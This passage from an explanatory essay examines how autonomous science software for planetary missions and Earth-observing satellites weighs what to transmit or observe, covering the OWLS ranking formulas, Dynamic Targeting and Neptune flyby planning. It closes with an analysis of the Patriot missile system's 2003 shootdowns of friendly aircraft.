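P is the probability that a track shows motility, d is the track's length in frames, and n is the number of frames in the whole recording. The sum covers the top five tracks. Its maximum is 5n, reached when all five tracks have a probability of 1 and last the whole recording, so dividing by 5n gives a utility between 0 and 1. If a recording of 300 frames has five tracks that each last 150 frames and have a probability of 0.8, its utility is 5 × 0.8 × 150 / 1,500 = 0.4.

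Each part of the formula reflects a judgment about what scientists want. The d stands for time, not distance, because an organism that stays in view longer gives scientists more to examine. A fast swimmer that soon leaves the picture scores less. An organism also scores less if the pump draws the water through faster, although its biology hasn't changed.

The number five matters even more. A recording with one unmistakable organism that swims throughout scores 1/5, or 0.2. A recording with five doubtful tracks, each with a probability of 0.4 and lasting half the recording, also scores 0.2. Scientists who had never seen life beyond Earth would presumably prefer the first recording, but the formula ranks the two equally. Once a recording has five unmistakable organisms that swim throughout, additional ones don't raise its score.

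The team chose this formula because it assumed that a properly concentrated sample containing life would contain more than one organism, and it cites Antarctic sites with about 74,000 cells per millilitre. If that assumption is wrong for Enceladus, the formula undervalues a recording of a single organism, even though the mission's purpose is to find life.

The phrase "top five" can be read in two ways. Wronkiewicz and colleagues write that they add up the five highest products of probability and length, but in their note on the equation they sort the tracks by probability alone. If probability alone decides, a particle that looks like a swimmer for two seconds with a probability of 0.9 could displace one that does so for the full 20 seconds with a probability of 0.8.

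A second program, FAME, scores recordings from a microscope that detects only glowing particles. Some cells glow because of what they contain, such as chlorophyll, and others because of an added dye. FAME's utility is the *median* brightness of the tracked particles. If three particles out of ten are bright and seven are dim, the median is dim, so this score favours recordings in which most particles glow strongly, and a few exceptionally bright cells barely affect it.

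The team's written requirements are clearer about the aim than either formula. The software has to make sure that at least one transmission contains compelling evidence of life, but it doesn't have to find every organism. False alarms do no harm as long as real detections are also sent, but if they push the real ones out of a transmission, the harm is "effectively" infinite. The software therefore needs to place real detections high enough on its list to be sent.

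### A penalty for repetition

If a lander ranked recordings by utility alone, it might send ten recordings of the same species. The ranking program, JEWEL, therefore uses *maximum marginal relevance*, a method that Carbonell and Goldstein published in 1998 for ordering documents, where a reader has little use for ten near-copies of one article. The method lowers the score of each remaining item according to how closely it resembles something already chosen:

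score = utility × diversity factor × data quality,

diversity factor = (1 − α) + α(1 − s).

Here s is the similarity between the candidate and the most similar recording already sent. It is 1 if they match exactly and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Operators set α between 0 and 1 to control how much similarity lowers the candidate's score. At α = 0 the diversity factor is always 1, so repetition does not lower the score, while at α = 1 an exact repeat scores zero.

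JEWEL measures similarity by comparing *diversity descriptors*. For HELM, a descriptor is nine numbers that describe the particles in a recording: the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their size, their speed and the distance between the start and end of their tracks. The data quality figure combines several automatic checks, such as whether the microscope shook. Somebody bumped it during development, and a bump can make drifting particles look as if they were swimming.

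In an example with invented numbers, the system has already sent recording A (utility 0.8) to Earth, and recordings B and C are waiting. B has a utility of 0.7 and a similarity to A of 0.9. C has a utility of 0.4 and a similarity to A of 0.1. Both have perfect data quality.

| α | Score of B | Score of C | Sent next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.38 | B, by very little |
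| 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 | C |

The order changes at an α of about 0.51, so 0.5 is not a neutral setting here, just as it was not for the weight in AEGIS. Data quality can also reverse the order. If B failed some checks and its quality fell to 0.5, it would score 0.35 even at α = 0, and C would go first.

JEWEL counts each recording it selects as sent, so it recalculates the scores after each choice. Wronkiewicz and colleagues tried three settings on their laboratory recordings. Ranking by utility alone favoured samples full of swimming *Bacillus subtilis*, a common bacterium. A balanced ranking with α = 1 kept some of these but added recordings with larger or faster particles. Ranking by diversity alone also selected recordings of natural water from Newport Beach, California.

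The formula above can't produce that last ranking because its three factors multiply, so a recording with a utility of zero scores zero however unusual it is. A strange object that doesn't swim would stay at the bottom at any α, so operators who want to explore have to remove utility from the calculation. Diversity also covers only what the nine numbers measure, so a cell with an extraordinary shape but an ordinary size and speed would look like a repeat.

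A high α also conflicts more fundamentally with the team's reason for wanting many recordings, which is that a single detection of life would be hard to defend. The best support for a detection may be another recording just like it, and a high α pushes that recording down the list. Wronkiewicz and colleagues suggest favouring utility at the start of a mission, and diversity once the main goals are met or if the first transmissions are disappointing. This seems right, but it means scientists have to keep adjusting α as they learn what is there.

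### The test on 41 recordings

To test how well HELM estimates utility, the team used 41 laboratory recordings of several microbes and of water collected in the field. Contractors from a data-labelling company tracked particles by hand through each video and marked them as motile or not, and the researchers then reviewed the labels. This produced 778 tracks, 213 of them motile.

The team calculated utility twice for each recording, once from HELM's tracks and probabilities and once from the human labels, and compared the resulting rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 0.529. If there were no ties, HELM and the labels agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The team had tuned HELM's tracking on some of the same recordings, so agreement may be slightly lower on new ones.

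HELM slightly overrated recordings of low value and underrated those of high value. In one overrated recording, people had labeled a single motile organism, which stayed in view almost throughout, so the utility calculated from their labels was just under 0.2. The sample was more crowded than HELM was designed for, and HELM found many tracks with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Its scores for recordings of this kind were 0.1 to 0.2 too high. Crowding may also inflate the score because only the best five tracks count, and a recording with more particles has more chances for five of them to look like swimmers by accident.

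HELM underrated one recording in which people had found ten motile organisms. The top five stayed in view for all 300 frames, which gives a perfect utility of 1. The particles were faint and sometimes overlapped, so HELM broke their paths into pieces. Its top five tracks lasted only about 200 frames and had probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a utility of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

Wronkiewicz and colleagues judge that crowded recordings' scores are not inflated enough to displace recordings of real interest. Their figures for these two recordings make that less certain. With one swimmer, the crowded recording would have scored about 0.3 to 0.4, nearly the same as one of the best recordings in the set.

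The reason for the low probabilities is also worrying. The organisms in the underrated recording swam in slow curves, which were rare in HELM's training data. The team recommends training it on more styles of swimming, both real and simulated. That would help with any style the team includes, but organisms on Enceladus might move in some other way.

A larger limitation is that the test includes no ranking by scientists. The "true" utilities (the quotation marks are the researchers') come from the same formula, with human tracks in place of HELM's. The labellers decided whether a particle was swimming, but nobody asked them or any biologist which recording to send first. If the formula had counted the top fifty tracks instead of the top five, the "true" ranking would have changed along with HELM's, and the correlation might have been just as good.

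The test therefore compares what the software computes with what the team wrote down, but doesn't show whether that matches what scientists want. The developers met scientists and instrument builders every two weeks while they worked on the software, so the formula is probably close to their views, but nobody measured how close. This would be fairly easy to measure because the team has published the recordings and labels. Several astrobiologists could watch the 41 videos and rank them without seeing any scores, and their rankings could then be compared with the label-based one.

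### What happened at Mono Lake

The team spent a week testing OWLS at Mono Lake in California, whose very salty water resembles what scientists expect on Europa or Enceladus. HELM assumes that particles are about 100 pixels apart, so that it can tell their paths apart. Particles in the lake water were much more crowded and constantly crossed paths, which made the tracking worse and the motility probabilities less reliable. This fits the team's simulations, in which crowding cut tracking performance by more than half even when the particles stood out clearly from the background.

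In several hours of recording, the team found only two organisms that were unmistakably swimming, and they were visible for 12 seconds. People found them in about ten minutes by looking through the motion history images. One had left a zigzag, and the other had crossed the drifting particles at an angle. These image summaries worked well, even though the part of the system that judges motility was performing poorly.

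Even with perfect tracking, the utility formula would have helped little here. In a 20-second recording, 12 seconds of swimming by one organism, detected with certainty, scores 12 / (5 × 20) = 0.12. In the laboratory, crowding alone had inflated scores by 0.1 to 0.2, so a crowded recording with nothing alive in it could have outranked the recordings of the only clear swimmers in the lake. The quality check for crowding wouldn't have solved this, because it would have marked down the recordings with the swimmers too.

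The lake was also full of life that HELM isn't designed to find. The fluorescence microscope recorded many cells that glowed like chlorophyll, about 23 times more at a depth of 5 metres than at 35, but none of them was swimming. On a mission with only the holographic microscope, these algae would have done little or nothing to raise the recordings' ranking. This is a good argument for carrying several instruments that look for different signs of life.

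HELM warned the team about the crowding on the first day. On the fourth day the scientists diluted a sample, as the warning suggested, but an instrument fault spoiled the recording. The field test therefore doesn't show how well the ranking works on natural water that meets HELM's assumptions. Nobody labelled the field recordings, so there may have been swimmers that both HELM and the people missed.

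At the lake, people could look at a summary of every recording, which took 10 to 20 minutes for each day's set, but from Enceladus they would see only what the lander sent. A random audit based on motion history images would take little transmission time, because the images average 355 kilobytes each and the Orbilander could send a hundred of them in a little over two hours.

### How operators can correct the ranking

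The designers expected the ranking to be wrong sometimes and gave operators several ways to change it. The simplest is *priority bins*, which space missions already use. JEWEL sends everything in the top bin before the next, so scientists who know in advance that a sample is important can put its recordings in a high bin. They can also use bins to guarantee each instrument a share of the transmission, regardless of the scores.

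*Manual overrides* let operators replace an individual recording's utility if they think it is wrong, or move the recording to another bin. In the example above, scientists who wanted B because it resembled A could move it to the top bin, and α would no longer matter. Under the team's requirements, the system must honour such requests ahead of everything else.

Operators can make lasting changes by uploading a new configuration. A plain-text file sets the limits for the quality checks, and the team designed the software to accept new definitions of utility and diversity as well as a retrained classifier. Because the raw recordings stay on board, HELM can process them again under the new settings. Nobody needed to reconfigure anything at Mono Lake, so the team showed that the file could be edited, but not that scientists could use it to fix a bad ranking.

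All these tools depend on people noticing that something is wrong, and operators can't override the score of a recording they know nothing about. Under the requirements, the software must therefore send a very small summary of the recordings it ranked low, along with a log of its quality checks. JEWEL also produces an interactive report that shows the total utility sent so far, how the recordings differ and which ones had quality problems.

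JPL's *DECISION* (2024) presents a tool that helps scientists and operators choose better settings without being specialists in machine learning. They select labelled data, the settings they are willing to change and a measure of success, such as accuracy, precision or memory use. The tool then searches for the best combination of settings and keeps a record of the decisions. This could make HELM better at following particles, but a search scored against labelled tracks wouldn't show whether five was the wrong number of tracks to count.

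### The same rule with other instruments

Several members of the OWLS team have since turned the ranking method into general software. *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft* (Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues, 2025) describes this software, SYNOPSIS, which combines utility and diversity through the same α and keeps the bins and overrides. It also lets scientists write rules that connect instruments, such as a rule that can raise the priority of both results when two instruments find signs of life in the same sample.

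They tested it on real data that Curiosity collected at 11 places on Mars, in a simulation where the link to Earth had become very poor. Utility was the amount of manganese the rover's laser had detected, since manganese can be a sign of past water. The other eight oxides formed the diversity descriptor. With α = 1, a measurement with a manganese score of 0.754 ranked third, ahead of two with a score of 1, because its other oxides differed more from those of the measurements already chosen.

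The rules also needed numbers. Every close-up photograph of a target started with a utility of 0.1, which tripled if the laser had found a manganese score of at least 0.75 there. As a result, photographs of manganese-rich rocks moved up the list. The logic is sensible, but all three numbers are priorities that somebody chose by hand.

Sending data in the order SYNOPSIS chose always accumulated utility faster than sending it in the order the rover had collected it. With α = 0, no other order could do better, because the software sorts the data by utility and the researchers then add up that same utility. The gain in diversity was smaller and less consistent. As with the 41 recordings, the simulation includes no independent judgment of what scientists would have wanted first. Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues say that experts must help define utility and diversity for each instrument, but their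 article does not cover that work.

Ranking for transmission is still mostly a plan for future missions to the outer solar system. *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology* (2025) lists it among future applications, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) calls for scientists to work with the software before launch so they can trust its choices. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (2025) addresses the related problem of choosing the order in which the Orbilander runs its life-detection instruments.

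Instruments that already act on their own data do so within narrow limits. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), an X-ray instrument on Perseverance can extend a measurement from 10 seconds to 40 when the first readings match a rule that people wrote on Earth. NASA intends to use such software first on Earth, to help scientists interpret data sent back by a life-detection instrument on the planned European rover Rosalind Franklin. At that stage a wrong ranking can't cause data to be lost, and scientists can compare the software's results with their own before it decides what to measure.

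## Telling a spacecraft what matters and predicting what it will do

An OWLS lander would keep its raw recordings, so scientists could correct a bad ranking and process the data again. Mistakes are harder to correct on a satellite that chooses where to point its camera, because it travels at about 7.5 km per second and can't photograph a scene it has already passed. Its operators have to state their priorities beforehand, and it helps if they can predict how the software will act on them. JPL has worked on both problems, testing a system called Dynamic Targeting in orbit in 2025 and studying how a team on Earth might direct a spacecraft at Neptune that makes many of its own decisions.

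### Looking ahead for gaps in the clouds

With Dynamic Targeting, a satellite examines the scene ahead and then decides where to point its main sensor. JPL tested it in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it tilts forward to take a look-ahead image, then tilts back and aims while its computer analyses that image. The manoeuvre takes 60 to 90 seconds, according to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter*.

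A neural network first marks the clouds. The software then calculates the cloud cover at each position across the satellite's path and adds up the values in each window of a fixed width. It selects the window with the lowest total and looks up the matching camera angle in a table that the team computed on the ground, according to slides from NASA JPL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the look-ahead image has five strips with cloud cover of 80%, 60%, 10%, 20% and 70%, and that the camera can cover two neighbouring strips. The four totals are 140, 70, 30 and 90, so the satellite photographs the third and fourth strips.

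This priority weighting is about as simple as one can be, because cloud is the only factor and it counts against a window. A clear view of empty ocean therefore ranks as high as a clear view of a burning forest. That suits operators who only want usable pictures of the ground. NASA JPL lists as the next tests storm hunting, which requires favoring cloud, and a search for the heat of wildfires and eruptions.

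By the end of August 2025 the team had run eight tests in orbit. They showed that the satellite can finish the cycle in time, which was the main engineering difficulty. Measuring how much it gains would require comparing many of its pictures with the ones it would have taken pointing straight down. Kangaslahti, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data*, note such a gain for TANSO-FTS-2, an instrument on a Japanese satellite. Choosing targets to avoid cloud gave the instrument 1.8 times as many clear views.

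There is little to report from orbit since then. Loft Orbital, a company that operates satellites for other organisations, announced in 2026 that it would host more of JPL's software, with demonstrations from June that year and further deployments in 2027 and 2028. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) describes NAVI-Orbital, JPL software that runs on the satellite YAM-9 and lets operators write a prompt saying what to look for. It reached 88.2% accuracy in tests on the ground but had made only two captures in orbit, far too few to tell whether it is as accurate there.

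### Values in powers of ten

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried more elaborate priorities in simulation. Their satellite could take 100 pictures in a flight of 30 to 35 minutes, and they gave it four different sets of values:

- For cloud avoidance, a cloudy view is worth 1 and a clear view 10.
- For populated areas, a cloudy view is worth 1 and a clear view is worth 10^(p/10,000 + 1), where p is the number of people per square kilometre.
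- For known targets, a clear view inside one of 20 chosen areas is worth 100, any other clear view 10, and a cloudy view 1.
- For storm hunting, a view is worth 100^(r/r_max), where r is the rate of rainfall and r_max the highest rate in the data.

The researchers explain what each set of numbers is meant to encourage and say they used powers of ten for consistency. They don't report asking scientists or customers whether the numbers matched what they wanted.

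Under the population formula, empty land is worth 10, a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre is worth 100, and one with 20,000 is worth 1,000. The most valuable spot in the simulation was worth about 1,477, so one clear picture of it would earn more than an entire flight that took all 100 of its pictures over clear, empty countryside, which would earn 1,000. Some customers might agree with that weighting, but a scientist who had only asked the satellite to favour cities would probably be surprised.

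The choice of values also affected which planning method did best. The percentages below compare each planner with an idealised satellite that knows the best targets in advance and can turn instantly.

| Planner | Clouds only | Population | Known targets | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points straight down | 41.9% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 24.4% |
| Looks ahead and spreads its pictures evenly | 97.5% | 49.9% | 44.7% | 47.5% |
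| Looks ahead and knows the fixed targets | not tested | 52.0% | 64.9% | not tested |
| Looks ahead and uses weather-satellite data | 99.9% | 72.8% | 63.3% | 67.2% |

In the first three columns, the satellite flies the same routes under the same clouds, and only the values differ. Weather satellites in much higher orbits can show the planner its whole route in advance. This helps a great deal when a few cities hold most of the value, since the planner has to save its pictures for them, but hardly at all when all clear ground is worth the same, because there is usually some within reach. An engineer deciding whether to build a link to the weather satellites would therefore first need to know the operators' real values. The percentages don't reveal these, because the same values guide the planner and score its results, as with the utility formula for OWLS.

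Kangaslahti, Candela and colleagues (2024) found another fault in earlier versions of Dynamic Targeting, which gave a target the same value no matter how often the satellite had already observed it. OWLS avoids this by penalizing repetition.

Sometimes nobody can assign a value from the look-ahead image. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (Zilberstein, Candela and Chien, 2025) describes a simulated satellite that takes detailed measurements of volcanic plumes. The look-ahead image shows where a plume is but not what the measurements will reveal, so the planner follows the plume's shape by tracing its edge, running along its middle or zigzagging across it. The researchers scored the results afterwards with two stand-ins for scientific interest: the plume's intensity at each measured point and how sharply the intensity changes there.

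One of their plume detectors found less than half of the plume pixels, marking only a small, intense part of each plume. On one of the zigzag paths, its measurements had an average intensity of 0.438, compared with 0.358 for a detector that found nearly all of the plume pixels. It also led to far fewer measurements, about 269 per scene instead of 554. Multiplying the averages gives a rough total intensity per scene of 118 for the weaker detector and 198 for the better one. The better detector is therefore preferable if scientists care about the total, but they might prefer the higher average if each measurement uses a lot of the spacecraft's resources.

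### Asking for more than fits

A radio signal takes about four hours to travel from Neptune to Earth, so a spacecraft flying past Neptune's moon Triton would be well past it before anyone could react to its pictures. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) used an imagined mission there to work out how scientists and engineers could direct a spacecraft that revises its own plan.

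On a conventional mission, the team cuts observations until the plan fits the available time, power and storage. Castano and colleagues propose that scientists submit more requests than will fit, rank them, and leave the final choice to the onboard planner. If a camera resets and an observation takes longer than expected, the planner can drop low-ranked targets and keep those that the mission will have only one chance to observe. It can also interrupt the mapping of Triton to photograph an erupting plume, then reschedule the remaining mapping to lose as little coverage as possible.

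The Neptune planner needs more detailed priorities than AEGIS does on Mars, because AEGIS compares rocks with other rocks, while the planner has to weigh part of a map against a plume. Castano and colleagues point out that current missions don't explicitly record how goals relate to one another, because people work this out in discussion. An onboard planner needs those relationships in a form it can use in its calculations.

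With the proposed tools, the team therefore specifies its goals, how it will measure progress, what is uncertain, and how the goals relate. A goal can depend on an earlier result, such as "photograph this plume if the detector confirms that it is still active". To illustrate measuring progress, the researchers describe a campaign that is 10% complete after one plume and 100% complete after ten. That scale gives the first plume the same importance as the tenth, although scientists who had never measured one up close might care far more about the first.

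Some decisions remain outside the ranking. In one scenario, the spacecraft watches for magnetic field lines that break and reconnect. It saves the detailed data if it detects such an event and discards them otherwise.

### Simulating the flyby before it happens

After the team enters its goals, the ground software runs a copy of the onboard planner on the most likely course of events. This quick check shows whether the goals conflict with one another or break a limit.

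The computer then makes a slower, more detailed forecast. The team has assigned probabilities to uncertainties such as how many plumes Triton might have, how long each activity might take and how often the camera might fail. The computer draws one value for each, simulates the flyby and records what the planner does. It repeats this thousands of times and groups similar outcomes into *clusters*, which it lists from most to least likely. When somebody adds a goal, arrows on the screen mark the outcomes that have become more or less likely.

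The team then examines the clusters that look bad, such as those where an important observation fails or the battery nearly runs out, and traces the cause. It can change a goal or a limit, or drop a request, and run the forecast again. When the team is satisfied, it uploads the network of goals and conditions, which the spacecraft uses to make its own schedule.

### Working out what happened

After a conventional flyby, engineers compare the spacecraft's data with a single prediction. After an autonomous one, they would have thousands of predictions, and several different outcomes could all match what the team wanted. The proposed software helps engineers find the cluster of predictions closest to what happened. It then lists events that were missing from those predictions and predicted events that did not occur.

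A report of "no plume" is especially hard to interpret because Triton may have had no active plumes or the detector's threshold may have been too high. Sending every image to Earth would settle the question but take too much transmission time. Castano and colleagues instead suggest estimating the probability of each explanation from the detector's known error rates and the expected frequency of plumes.

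This works less well when scientists expect few plumes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody set the detector wrongly. A correctly set detector misses 10% of plumes, a wrongly set one misses 90%, and neither raises false alarms. If scientists expect a plume on 60% of independent observations, a correctly set detector reports nothing with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and a wrongly set one with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. Five such reports in a row raise the chance of a wrong setting from 5% to about 65%. If scientists expect plumes on only 10% of observations, the same five reports raise it to just 7%.

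So whether the engineers trusted the detector would depend on a guess about how active Triton is. Randomly auditing even a few images from observations the detector had marked as empty could reveal missed plumes without relying on that guess.

### Six people try the tools

Castano and colleagues tested their approach with six people at JPL. Two of them, an investigation scientist and an autonomy engineer, came from the research team and already knew the scenario. The other four, who worked on flight projects, were a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. Over three days, the participants chose goals, reviewed simulations, approved a plan and analysed the data that came back. A facilitator operated mock-ups of the tools at their request.

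The exercise began with an unexpected plume in data from the previous flyby. A closer look would conflict with the existing plan, and the plume might have died down by the time the spacecraft returned. The facilitators guided the group towards a plan in which the spacecraft would photograph the plume only if its onboard detector found it still active.

The participants generally completed their tasks, and the researchers call the findings broadly favourable but preliminary. The study had six participants, two of them insiders, and used one fairly simple scenario, so it can reveal problems but not how common they are. It also didn't test whether the uploaded goals captured what the scientists wanted.

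One problem was that useful forecasts arrived late. The early screens gave rough estimates, and the group argued about which observations to give up. Only the later forecast, based on 10,000 simulated scenarios, showed a 2% chance of making all three observations the group wanted. One scientist complained that a team could spend a month on "arguments and drama for nothing" after assuming it could not make all three. The team could have used even a 2% chance as a starting point and looked for ways to raise it.

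### How much a lower chance costs

The most revealing disagreement arose when one scientist accepted a new observation into the plan. The chance that the spacecraft would make that scientist's original observation fell from almost 100% to 70%. It was still likely, but the scientist felt that the change had compromised it, and the group discussed middle-ground options, including a more relaxed plan that didn't use the autonomy. The scientist said they "would have pushed harder" if there had been any sign that the original plumes were very important and that the spacecraft couldn't photograph them again.

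The forecast gave the scientist a probability but no measure of the loss, and a ranking doesn't provide one either. Suppose the original observation has a value of 100 and ranks first, and the new one has a 60% chance of success. Adding the new one causes an expected loss of about 0.3 × 100 = 30. The new observation ranks second whether its value is 90 or 10, but the team should add it at 90, when the expected gain is 54, and leave it out at 10, when the expected gain is only 6.

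The value of the original observation also depends on whether a later flyby can repeat it. If one can, a failure may only delay the observation, but otherwise the team loses it for good. The scientist's remark suggests that nobody had made this clear during the negotiation. The uploaded priorities would then partly reflect who knew what could be lost and how hard they had argued.

Chance events during the flyby can also overturn the ranking. In the exercise, the spacecraft photographed the new plume, but because of a camera reset the researchers had added, it captured only the lower-priority of the two original features. The autonomy engineer explained that, in general, the top requests will almost certainly be carried out and the bottom ones almost certainly won't, but nobody knows where the cut-off is until the spacecraft runs the plan.

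Some scientists also objected to making such decisions with models of places that people know very little about. They found the results somewhat arbitrary and potentially contentious. Running more simulations wouldn't remove this objection, because it reduces only the sampling error. With n independent runs, the sampling error of an estimated probability p is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is less than half a percentage point for an estimate of 70% from 10,000 runs. But if plumes last half as long as the model assumes, the true chance could still be far from 70%.

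The mission planner took this calmly ("Such is planning"), and the autonomy engineer expected the models to improve as data arrived. That expectation is reasonable for a mission with many flybys, but later data would do little for an observation that the spacecraft can attempt only on the first. The team could run the forecast under several assumptions about Triton and see whether the preferred plan changes. It could also show the scientists pairs of simulated outcomes, ask which they prefer, and check whether the planner's priorities favour the same ones. Engineers can also infer weights from such choices, as a later section explains, but here the team should first find out whether the scientists agree with one another.

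## The Patriot missile system and friendly aircraft in 2003

The soldiers who operate Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, may have a minute or less to decide whether its software has judged a radar track correctly, while the planners in the Neptune exercise could run thousands of simulations before approving a plan. In the first weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

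The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry into the first loss. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. Both documents are public summaries of longer reports, and neither gives the numerical limits the software used. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, later studied the crews' part in the shootdowns. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

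### From a radar track to a class

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar follows each object in the sky as a track, and the software compares the track's flight profile and other characteristics with the criteria for different classes of object. In 2003, Patriot's main job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which have a fairly short range. Its crews also had to watch for *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal and could destroy the battery.

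One of the characteristics is the reply to an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The software counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile because hostile missiles don't reply, but a friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment doesn't reply either.

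A track's class then determined how urgent it was. Patriot was not assigned to engage aircraft in this war, so a track classed as an aircraft gave the crew no reason to fire. If the software classed the same track as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to shoot in self-defence.

The criteria therefore determined the balance between false alarms and undetected missiles, although they looked like a description of an anti-radiation missile. Broader criteria cause more false alarms but leave fewer missiles undetected. An engineer may be right to choose them, but the crew sees only the resulting symbol on a screen.

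### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started and found it working. After its mission over Iraq, the aircraft returned to Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. Its crew did the usual checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right position. The pilot then began to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base.

The descent made the Tornado's flight profile match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot battery's crew, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. According to the RAF board, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules allowed, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

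If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, giving them the evidence they lacked. But waiting would also have let a real missile come closer. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left to launch, but neither source explains its figure. The difference matters because a crew with a minute might be able to ask a neighbouring unit about the track, while a crew with 10 seconds could do little except accept or reject the symbol.

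### What the RAF board blamed

The board named eight contributory factors:

- **Classification criteria.** They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore "very broad". The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- **Rules of engagement.** They weren't strict enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.
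- **Firing doctrine and training.** The crew had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats and not on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.
- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
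- **Missing Mode 1 codes.** Nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment, possibly because of the poor communications.
- **The Tornado's IFF.** It had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about.
- **Routes and airspace control.** The planners of the return procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.
- **Instructions to aircrew.** The guidance on flying without a working IFF was misleading.

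The board never established exactly what went wrong with the Tornado's IFF. It found no firm evidence that the equipment had answered any signal during the mission, although a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. A power failure seemed most likely, because some power failures would not have triggered a warning in the cockpit.

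The missing Mode 1 codes may not have contributed to the shootdown. If the power failure disabled every mode, the Tornado wouldn't have answered a Mode 1 signal even if the codes had been loaded. The public summary lists the missing codes as a factor but doesn't address this possibility.

### The same criteria in a different war

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a period when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. About 60 Patriot units were monitoring the sky, so they had perhaps millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

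As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose broad criteria match 99% of anti-radiation missiles and 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft. Narrower criteria, written for one enemy's missiles, match 90% of the missiles and 1 in 20,000 friendly aircraft. Assume also that the battery fires at every match and always hits.

| War | Criteria | Missiles missed | Friendly aircraft lost | Chance that a match is a missile |
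|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles, 1,000 aircraft | Broad | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 missiles, 1,000 aircraft | Narrow | 10 | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| 1 missile, 10,000 aircraft | Broad | 0.01 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 missile, 10,000 aircraft | Narrow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 64% |

If a missed missile and a lost aircraft are equally bad, the threshold from the first section is 50%. The probability that a match under the broad criteria is a missile is far above 50% in the first war and far below it in the second, although the software is identical. Broad criteria lead to fewer losses than narrow ones in the first war (2 compared with about 10) but more in the second (about 10 compared with 0.6).

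An army that tested the broad criteria in a simulation of the first war would measure a precision of 99% and might reasonably tell its crews to trust them, but that figure would be nearly useless for predicting how the criteria would perform in the second war. The more useful figure is the share of friendly aircraft that the software misclassifies. That share would apply to the second war only if friendly aircraft flew in similar ways and their IFF worked equally well.

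IFF reliability also affects how strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy. If missiles never reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 100 when 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, but by only 10 when 10% fail. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, so a missing reply was weaker evidence of an enemy than it would have been with reliable equipment. The same problem had appeared in many earlier training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

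### The case for broad criteria

An anti-radiation missile that gets through can kill the crew and destroy the radar, leaving the troops behind the battery unprotected against ballistic missiles. Broad criteria guard against this. In the second invented war, they prevent 0.09 missed missiles but lead to the loss of 9.5 more aircraft, so they are worthwhile only if a missed missile is more than about 100 times as bad as a lost aircraft. Few commanders would accept that ratio for a single radar, but some might if they expected ballistic missiles with chemical warheads, as the coalition did.

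Narrow criteria also depend on good intelligence. If Iraq had secretly bought a new type of missile, criteria written for its known weapons might have missed it. The RAF board evidently thought the intelligence was good enough, but its public summary gives no estimate of how many missiles the narrower criteria would have missed, so nobody outside the inquiry can check whether the board struck the right balance.

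Patriot's success against ballistic missiles is little evidence of how well it identified anti-radiation missiles. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine successful ones against ballistic missiles and two against the friendly aircraft, which gives a precision of 82%. Recall was also excellent, because Patriot units engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area they had to defend. But the software had reported an anti-radiation missile in only one of the 11 engagements, the one that destroyed the Tornado.

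### A missile that did not exist

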